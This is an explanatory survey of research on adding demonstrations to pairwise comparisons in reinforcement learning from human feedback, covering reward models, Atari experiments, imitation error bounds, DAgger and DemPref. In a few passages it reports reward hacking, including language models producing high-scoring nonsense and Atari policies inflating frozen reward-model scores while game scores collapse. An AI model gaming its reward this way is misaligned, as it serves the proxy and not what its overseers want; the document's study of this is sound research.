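# Adding demonstrations to pairwise comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback

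## What comparisons leave out and what demonstrations could add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it where people can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer from a chatbot, but nobody can write down a formula for it. Usually, a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. This choice, called a comparison or preference, is quick to make, but the system learns little from it. One remedy is to let people also produce examples of the behaviour they want, called demonstrations, and to train on both kinds of data.

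*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists learning from demonstrations among the ways to address problems with human feedback. It cites *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık et al., 2020) for systematic methods of combining demonstrations with comparisons. But it also notes that demonstrating a task takes more effort and expertise than judging it, and that the demonstrator's talent limits the quality of the data.

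Casper and colleagues cover all of this in one paragraph of a long survey. They did not test the idea, and they do not say how much of each kind of data a developer would need. Adding demonstrations would also give up part of an advantage they credit to RLHF, that judging is often easier than demonstrating.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF trains a policy, the part of the system that chooses actions or writes outputs. For a chatbot, the policy is a language model already trained on a large body of text. The process has three steps, which developers often repeat. First, people judge samples of what the policy produces. Next, the developer fits a reward model to those judgments. This is a learned function that scores behaviour in place of people during training. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps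 the policy close to its starting point. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense that scores well. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward model through behaviour that people do not want.

The second step has a gap to bridge. People supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give in this form:

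$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions (for a language model, a prompt and its response). $R$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory to the second. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 73 per cent if the first trajectory scores one point higher, and to 95 per cent if it scores three points higher. Training adjusts $R$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

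The formula is a special case of the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. People are more likely to choose a better option, but they sometimes choose a worse one. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted probabilities.

### How little one answer carries

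A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and less if the answer was predictable. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons provide "a few hundred bits per hour per human". Their other figures give a similar result. They estimate 750 answers an hour, for pairs of video clips less than two seconds long, and they observed that annotators got 5 to 10 per cent of answers wrong. At that error rate, each answer carries at most 0.5 to 0.7 bits, which makes roughly 400 to 540 bits an hour, about what a computer needs to store one line of plain text.

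Each answer provides so little information that many different reward models can fit the same data. Kaufmann and colleagues point to one result, causal confusion, in which the reward model rewards a feature that merely happened to accompany the good behaviour.

The answers also leave out how much better the winner was. Ibarz and colleagues observe that comparing a reward of 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link the two through intermediate rewards.

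The Bradley-Terry model tries to get around this by inferring the strength of a preference from its frequency. If people nearly always choose one option over another, the model treats it as much better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reject that inference. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the frequencies match, the model assigns both improvements the same size, even though the medical one matters more. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to measure. This second objection is weaker because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, but pooling does not help the model tell that the medical improvement is larger.

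They also prove that no training algorithm that receives only comparisons can always select the model its developer would most prefer, because improving some answers often worsens others, and comparisons do not show which trade-offs are worth making. The theorem does not establish how often comparisons lead to a bad choice in practice.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which leaving out the strength of preferences reverses the result. An evaluator always judges actions of type A to be worth 1. Actions of type B are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise judges them to be worth 0. When the evaluator compares an A with a B, A wins 60 per cent of the time, by 1 to 0, and B wins the other 40 per cent, by 10 to 1. The comparisons don't record these margins, so a reward model fitted to them scores A about 0.4 points above B, and the policy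 learns to do A. Yet B's average value, even as this evaluator judges it, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times that of A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, generalise the example. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not part of the reward model's input, such as whether the evaluator in the example noticed B's worth. Under hidden context, training on comparisons ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot in general recover the ranking by average value, whereas fitting a model to numerical ratings can. Comparisons normally give the right order if people's errors scatter in the same way around every option, but they fail when the errors differ between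 options, as they do with B.

Demonstrations would not favour B either. A demonstrator with the same blind spot would do B only in the 40 per cent of cases where its worth was apparent, so most of the demonstrations would show A. A signal that includes the size of the preference would help, such as the evaluator's own ratings, which average 4 for B and 1 for A even with the blind spot.

### The price of richer feedback

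Casper and colleagues discuss several signals richer than pairwise comparisons and find a drawback in each. People calibrate ratings differently, and giving a number takes more thought than picking the better of two outputs. Corrections, in which a person improves on the system's output, take effort and skill, as demonstrations do. Comments in ordinary language can carry a lot of information but are hard to turn into a reward. The survey classes this trade-off between richness and efficiency as fundamental, meaning that better technique within RLHF can ease it but not remove it.

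Ratings, at least, may add less work than the survey suggests. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labellers reported that each one took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. That evidence is anecdotal, and the payments were hypothetical. If it holds up, a developer who lacks only the strength of preferences can get it faster from ratings than from demonstrations, so the case for demonstrations has to rest on something else.

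### What a demonstration adds

There are two main ways to use a demonstration. Behavioural cloning, called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models, trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes it as inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour.

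Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee across a desk, steering around a laptop. Behavioural cloning reproduces the movements. Inverse reinforcement learning might yield a reward function that penalises passing close to laptops, which would still apply if the laptop moved. A learned reward could also let the policy pursue the demonstrator's goal more skilfully than the demonstrator did, which copying alone does not. Kaufmann and colleagues report that, in practice, inverse reinforcement learning struggles to outperform its demonstrators.

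A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because it selects from more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison as a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. For example, if a route has ten moves with four possible directions at each, there are 4¹⁰ possible routes, a little over a million, and identifying one takes 20 bits. This is an upper limit on what the route reveals about the person's preferences, because many of those bits may concern details the person does not care about.

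Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and demonstrations with a small grid on which a robot has to reach a goal near a rug. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal, one of them across the rug, rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal. A single demonstration rules out reward functions that make the goal bad as well as those that make a dirty rug good, because the person could have chosen a route that stopped short of the goal or grazed the rug, and did not.

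Another advantage of demonstrations is that they come from outside the system, so they can introduce good moves that the policy has never made. In a comparison, people can choose only between things that the policy has already done. Ibarz and colleagues point out that if the policy is still acting more or less at random, the clips look much alike and the person has little of use to convey.

Despite these two advantages, demonstrations are not always more informative than comparisons. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs a simple environment in which a few settings determine which of the two is more informative. Comparisons could be more informative when many options are almost equally good, because a person's free choice among them may be close to arbitrary, while a well-chosen pair can isolate the one difference that matters.

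Even a perfect demonstration leaves the reward ambiguous, because people can have different reasons for the same action. The person with the mug may have taken the longer way to protect the laptop, or just because it was more comfortable. Doubling every reward would also leave the best route unchanged, so no number of perfect demonstrations can determine the scale of the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of ambiguity affects both demonstrations and comparisons, and remains even with infinite data. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same behaviour. If they don't, combining demonstrations with comparisons may remove some of it, because the two can provide complementary information.

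Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the demonstrator behaves. Most algorithms assume that the person acts almost optimally, with some random error. Skalse and Abate object that real people weigh delays and risks in ways this assumption misses, so the inferred reward may be systematically wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Adding comparisons does not remove these problems, and Casper and colleagues warn that methods for combining demonstrations and comparisons are sensitive to what they assume about the human.

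Demonstrations are also limited by the demonstrator's attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that someone guiding a robot arm cannot keep track of everything at once. A person who teaches a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen may avoid the hot stove consistently but let the blade come too close to bystanders. The demonstrations then reliably show how to treat the stove but are misleading about the bystanders. Asking for more demonstrations gives the same task to the person who has just struggled with it. Merker and colleagues instead have the robot identify which features the demonstrations neglected and ask for comparisons about those.

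In simulations, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with human users, aiming the questions in this way significantly improved the reward that the robot learned. Telling people which features to attend to when they answered also significantly improved it, and each measure made the other more effective. Here comparisons fill the gaps in demonstrations, the reverse of the remedy in the 2023 survey. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) similarly recommends that robots start with demonstrations, which give a broad but noisy picture of what the person wants, and then use comparisons to clarify the remaining details.

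## 2018: demonstrations and comparisons together in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tried this order, demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, on nine Atari games. The games were suitable because each one keeps a score. The researchers hid the score from the policy but could still use it to measure how well the policy played.

The researchers also used the game's score to replace the human judge in most of their experiments. A program compared clips of play by the points earned in each, which let them run many experiments cheaply. The demonstrations, however, came from an expert human game tester, who played each game three to nine times. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had already used the same recordings to train a policy that received the game's score as its reward.

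### The training protocol

Training went through six steps:

1. The policy learns to copy the expert's moves from the demonstrations.
2. The policy plays on its own, and the system cuts clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. A judge compares pairs of clips. The judge can prefer one, call them equal, or declare that they cannot be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.
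4. In some experiments, the system adds comparisons without asking the judge. It pairs each of the policy's clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the expert's clip as better. A first batch of 500 comparisons produces 1,000 of these automatic labels.
5. The reward model trains on all the comparisons. The policy then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
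6. Reinforcement learning begins. The policy plays 100,000 steps, the judge compares new clips from that play, and the reward model trains on the larger set of comparisons. This cycle runs 500 times, for 50 million steps in all.

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, with 500 collected before reinforcement learning began and the rest collected at a declining rate during it. The researchers also tried a half, a quarter and a sixth (1,133) of that number. Even 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the policy's play, so the reward model has to generalise to the rest.

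In the basic version, without step 4, the demonstrations train only the policy. With the automatic labels, they also train the reward model, which brings the method close to inverse reinforcement learning. Labeling this way assumes that any moment of the expert's play is better than any moment of the policy's early play.

### How the policy stays close to the expert

The policy estimates a Q-value, the total future reward after taking an action, for each of the 18 possible joystick actions and nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Demonstrations alone are a poor basis for these estimates because the expert took only one action in each situation. They provide no evidence about the other 17, whose estimated values could be far too high. Hester and colleagues found that a policy trained on demonstrations without a correction for this started with much lower scores.

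Their correction, which Ibarz and colleagues also used, is a large-margin loss:

$$J_E = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a_E$ is the action the expert took, and $a$ ranges over all the actions. The margin $l$ is zero for the expert's action and a fixed positive number for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues set that number to 1. Training minimizes the loss, which reaches zero only when the expert's action is worth at least 1 more than any alternative.

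Suppose the policy assigns a value of 5 to the expert's action and 4.6 to the best alternative. It would already choose the expert's action, but the loss is still 4.6 + 1 − 5 = 0.6, so training pushes the two values further apart. This effect is strong because the researchers scaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of only 0.05 per step.

The demonstrations stay in the training data for the whole run, and the margin loss applies only to them. During reinforcement learning, the policy therefore has to earn reward while still preferring the expert's moves in situations the expert encountered.

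### What each kind of data contributed

The combination beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. It won in every condition in six of the nine games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to win in seven. But imitation is a weak baseline in Atari games. When Hester and colleagues tested it on 42 games, it scored below the demonstrator in every one.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained policies on comparisons alone to find out what the demonstrations added. The table gives average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons. The scores in the last column come from runs that included automatic labels.

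| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more comparisons | 35,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
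| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Demonstrations made the largest difference in the first four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of clips from a policy starting from scratch contain none, and the judge can only call them equal. A policy that starts by copying the expert reaches parts of the game where the judge can prefer one clip to another. In Q\*bert, 1,133 comparisons with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 without them.

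A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half gave about the same scores as the full set. The automatic labels helped in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, but made little difference in most other games. In Private Eye the labels were essential, because comparisons without them seriously damaged the policy learned by imitation.

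In the other five games, demonstrations added little or hurt performance. Small differences in the table may be noise, since the researchers ran each experiment only three times. The score in Breakout, for example, depends heavily on whether the policy happens to learn to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

The combination outscored the expert in Breakout, Pong and Enduro, but so did comparisons alone. In the four games where demonstrations helped most, the policy trained on both remained well below the expert. The learned reward was responsible for only part of that gap. Ibarz and colleagues compared their results with those of the same learning algorithm trained on the true score. That version reached only 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge, so even a perfect reward model would have left a large gap there. In Hero it reached 106,000, three times the result with the learned reward.

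### Human time and human judges

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The demonstrations, recorded at 15 steps a second, took from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. Recording them therefore adds 2 to 15 per cent to the nine hours, while halving the number of comparisons saves four and a half hours.

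This calculation leaves out the time the expert spent becoming good at the games. It also relies mainly on the simulated judge, which was usually at least as good as a human one. When contractors made the comparisons instead, the policy did better only in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of the damage came from mistaken answers, which had little effect in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also favored behavior that earns no points. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. All these runs included expert demonstrations but not the automatic labels, so the demonstrations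 could not correct the reward model.

### When the expert is weak

In the racing game Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points. The policy scored 1,600 when trained on comparisons alone and 1,200 when demonstrations were added. More comparisons raised the score only in the runs without demonstrations. The policy could easily outscore the expert, but the margin loss kept pushing it towards the expert's moves.

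The researchers tried to fix this by gradually phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still needed the expert's guidance. A developer choosing between these settings would have to know whether the policy would outperform its demonstrator, which may be hard to predict for a task without a score.

Automatic labels can cause a similar problem. They lowered scores in Breakout, where the system labelled the expert's clips as better even though the expert never sent the ball behind the wall.

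### Reward hacking with a frozen reward model

In another experiment, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used each one to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where clear reward hacking drove the reward model's scores up while the game scores collapsed.

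Demonstrations did not prevent this, even though the original policies had depended on them in these three games. One likely reason is that experts demonstrate good play, so their demonstrations don't include the strange behaviour a policy may discover when it searches for reward. Continued comparisons can correct such behaviour because it appears in the policy's clips, where the judge can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the comparisons had stopped, although game scores sometimes dipped temporarily while comparisons continued.

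### How errors of imitation compound

The policy was also sensitive to small visual differences between the demonstrations and live play. The researchers had blanked out the on-screen score so that the policy could not read it, but they accidentally did this slightly differently in the two settings. The mismatch cut scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. They tried to make the policy less sensitive by adding noise and other safeguards during training, but every attempt hurt performance significantly.

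Imitation can create a mismatch like this without any accident. Suppose a policy has learned to drive by copying an expert who always stays in the middle of the road. If the car drifts slightly to one side, the view ahead no longer matches the demonstrations, and the policy may steer badly and make the car drift further. The expert never drifted, so the demonstrations do not show how to recover.

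Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that, in situations the expert visited, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. If the task has $T$ steps and each error costs 1 point, separate errors would cost $T\varepsilon$ points on average. But a single error can also lead the policy into unfamiliar situations where it keeps making mistakes until the task ends, at a cost of up to $T$ points. Since this can begin at any of the $T$ steps, the bound on the total cost $J$ is

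$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. With one error in 10,000 actions, the extra cost is at most 1 point over 100 steps but can reach 100 points over 1,000 steps. If the errors stayed separate, it would be 0.01 and 0.1 points.

The classic solution is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a policy to imitate the expert. The policy then acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's errors lead to.

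DAgger reduces the extra loss to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learned policies visit, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$. If an error is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

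DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, and Hester and colleagues point out that it cannot improve on that expert. Labelling every situation is also a lot of work. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes variants that reduce it. ThriftyDAgger calls on the expert only when a situation is unfamiliar or the policy seems likely to fail. In HG-DAgger, the expert judges when the policy is performing poorly and steps in.

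The comparisons in the Atari experiments provide feedback on situations the expert never reached, because the judge sees clips of the policy's own play throughout training. They also allow the policy to outperform the expert, but the policy has to find the right moves by trial and error.

### When the bound is too pessimistic or too mild

The square of the task's length is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary imitation can avoid it. Their result covers policies that use the same parameters at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. This is already common practice. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly, the expected loss is at most proportional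 to

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a task can give, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. A longer task offers more chances to make a mistake, but each demonstration of it also contains more examples. If every step can earn a point, $R$ grows with length, and so does the loss, but only in proportion. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert during training, DAgger included, can do better in general.

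Foster and colleagues tested this on Beamrider, one of the nine games in the 2018 study, and found that longer play did not make imitation worse. But their expert was a neural network with the same design as the learner, which guaranteed that the learner could represent it. There is no such guarantee with a human expert. Hester and colleagues found that in most games their network could not reproduce all of the demonstrator's choices, even on the recordings used to train it. They suggest that people may use information that the network does not receive.

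Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that when the learner cannot represent the expert, its error can again compound, growing with the length of the sequence, even if the best policy available to the learner would have stayed close to the expert throughout. The result also covers language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, a form of behavioural cloning.

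The case against DAgger also depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the individual situations that the expert labels. They prove that a version of DAgger that asks about one situation at a time can beat ordinary imitation when errors are easy to recover from and answering a query takes not much more effort than recording an action. On several simulated movement tasks, this version matched or beat imitation with half as many labels.

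The classic bound can underestimate the error for robots. An Atari policy chooses among 18 actions and can copy the expert's choice exactly, but a robot arm moves by continuous amounts and will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, this can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out on their own. The result applies to any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning.

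Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem. Imitation works if the demonstrations vary enough around the expert's usual path. Another option is action chunking, in which the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out before its next observation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested chunking on 90 simulated manipulation tasks. A policy that chose one action at a time, using observations from several steps earlier, did as well as chunking or better. Much of the benefit on these tasks seems to come from reacting to older observations, which reduces compounding and fits the delays in human movement.

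*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to learn an expert's behaviour without the expert's occasional mistakes. If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. When 1 per cent of the expert's actions are mistakes, the paper's formula multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 3 for a task of 100 steps and by more than 20,000 for one of 1,000 steps. If the learner can instead ask the same imperfect expert about situations it reaches itself, as in DAgger, the number of rounds needed grows no faster than the square of the task's length.

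## 2019 to 2022: one probabilistic model for both kinds of feedback

In the Atari experiments, the demonstrations mainly trained the policy, while the comparisons trained the reward model. Robotics researchers instead treated both kinds of feedback as evidence about the person's unknown reward function. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, DemPref, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* developed it further.

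DemPref has to work with little data, because few people would answer thousands of questions to teach a robot arm one task. It therefore assumes a very simple reward, a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$. For a simulated car, they are its speed, its heading, and its distances from the middle of the lane and from other cars. The designer chooses the features in advance, so the robot has to learn only a few numbers, the weights $w$. If the designer leaves out a feature that matters to the user, the robot cannot learn it from feedback.

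### From feedback to a belief about the weights

DemPref assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. These probabilities make up its belief, and at the start they are all equal. Each piece of feedback then raises the probability of the weights that make that feedback likely, following Bayes' theorem. This requires a formula for how likely each response is, and the Boltzmann-rational model supplies one for demonstrations and one for comparisons:

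$$P(\xi_D \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_D\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_D)\big)}{\sum_{\xi}\exp\big(\beta_D\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big)}$$

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)\big)+\exp\big(\beta_C\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_2)\big)}$$

The first denominator covers every trajectory the person could have demonstrated, and the second covers only the two being compared. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person's choices follow their true reward. If β is zero, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. The higher β is, the more each response changes the robot's belief. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* sets β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons in most of its experiments, which treats people's answers as far more reliable than their control of the robot.

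The published method leaves out the first denominator and makes the initial belief proportional to $\exp(\beta_D\, w\cdot\Phi(\xi_D))$, multiplied over all the demonstrations. But the denominator depends on $w$, so dropping it changes the result. If every possible route crosses the same bridge, a demonstration gives no evidence about whether the person likes bridges. The bridge cancels out in the full formula, but in the shortened one crossing it counts as evidence that they do. The denominator is a sum that is often too large to compute, and other methods approximate it.

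### A worked example

Suppose a user may care about speed, with weights (1, 0), about clearance from other cars, with weights (0, 1), or about both, with weights (0.7, 0.7). Each is equally likely at first, and β is 1 throughout. The car can drive in four ways:

- fast, with features (2, 0)
- wide, with features (0, 2)
- balanced, with features (1.5, 1.5)
- idle, with features (0, 0)

The user demonstrates the balanced trajectory. For someone who cares only about speed, the four trajectories have rewards 2, 0, 1.5 and 0, so the probability of this demonstration is $e^{1.5}/(e^2+1+e^{1.5}+1)$, or 0.32. The robot then asks whether the user prefers the fast or the wide trajectory, and the user picks the fast one.

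| User cares about | Probability of demonstrating balanced | Belief after the demonstration | Probability of preferring fast to wide | Belief after both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Clearance | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The demonstration makes it more likely that the user cares about both speed and clearance, but it cannot distinguish a user who cares only about speed from one who cares only about clearance. The comparison distinguishes these two users but leaves the probability of "both" at 0.42, because a user who cares equally about both has no reason to prefer either option.

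With β at 5 instead of 1, the demonstration alone would have raised the probability of "both" to 0.86. With β at 1, leaving out the denominator would have given 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, which is a small error in this case.

### Choosing questions and deciding when to stop

DemPref picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$H(\text{answer} \mid \text{belief}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

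$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is how uncertain the person would be. The robot should therefore ask questions whose answers it cannot predict but the person finds obvious. In the example, the robot could ask about six pairs of trajectories after the demonstration. Asking the user to compare fast with wide would yield 0.27 bits of information on average, three times as much as the next best pair. Comparing balanced with idle would yield less than 0.01 bits, because almost any user would choose balanced.

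The 2019 version used a different rule, volume removal, which depends only on the robot's uncertainty. By that standard, a question with two identical options is ideal, because nobody can predict the answer. The rule can also favour nearly identical choices, such as merging into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. When the researchers tested both rules on three tasks, participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three.

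Answering questions also takes the person's time. DemPref can subtract a penalty for that time from each question's information gain, and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. The designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the person's time is worth. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a proof that this is the best time to stop, but the proof assumes that later questions are fixed in advance. In practice, the robot could stop too early if it needed the answer to a low-value question to choose a valuable one next.

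### Results in simulation and with people

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a target with a robot arm. A program with fixed weights stood in for the user, and the researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the program's weights. One demonstration followed by 10 questions did as well as 30 questions alone in driving, 35 in landing and 20 with the arm.

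More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one in landing and in the early stages of driving. With the arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm. Because DemPref multiplies the demonstrations' probabilities, several poor ones can make the robot more confident in the wrong weights, which then take longer to correct through questions.

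Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person used both inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts because they had worked about equally well with a simulated user.

Participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often did not reach for the target, because it had learned to avoid the block too strongly. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30). The system needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, for a total of 11 minutes of waiting.

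No one in this study taught the robot with questions alone, so the study supports adding questions to demonstrations but doesn't test whether a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed. The evidence for that reduction comes from simulated users.

### Do demonstrations have to come first?

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* includes a theorem that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking questions first. The argument is that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the robot receives it, but the robot can choose better questions after receiving it.

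For a single question, this follows directly, because the robot picks the most informative question given everything it knows. But DemPref asks a series of questions and chooses each one greedily, without planning ahead, and a greedy series is not always the most informative one. Suppose that after a demonstration ten reward functions, numbered 1 to 10, remain equally likely. The user makes no mistakes, and the robot has time for two of these three questions:

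- Question X separates 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 from the rest, and is worth 1 bit.
- Question Y separates 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the rest, and is worth 0.97 bits.
- Question Z separates 1, 2, 5 and 6 from the rest, and is also worth 0.97 bits.

A greedy robot asks X first. Asking Y or Z next adds only 0.85 bits, for a total of 1.85, because the answer overlaps with what X already revealed. Y and Z together would have given 1.92 bits. A robot that chose its questions before seeing the demonstration might have picked Y and Z, and the proof does not rule this out. The proof holds if the robot plans the whole series optimally, but that is generally too hard to compute. The paper acknowledges that greedy information gain has no theoretical guarantees.

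The researchers also tested the order in four simulated tasks, with 15 questions and one demonstration, which was the best trajectory available and had no human error. They used only one because the order made very little difference with more. Runs that used the demonstration first were consistently more accurate than runs that added it after the questions, but the differences were small. Leaving the demonstration out reduced accuracy much more than using it last, especially when there had been few questions.

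### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues extend the same model well beyond demonstrations and comparisons. They treat any feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, which they call a reward-rational choice. To interpret a piece of feedback, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for, and can then apply the same Boltzmann-rational formula whatever the type of feedback.

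This lets a robot learn from actions that people do not intend as teaching. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching it off stands for the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it on stands for the robot finishing what it was doing, so the robot can infer that the person probably preferred that it stop. The robot can combine this evidence with a demonstration and a comparison by multiplying the probabilities of the three responses, provided that each response depends only on the reward and not on the others.

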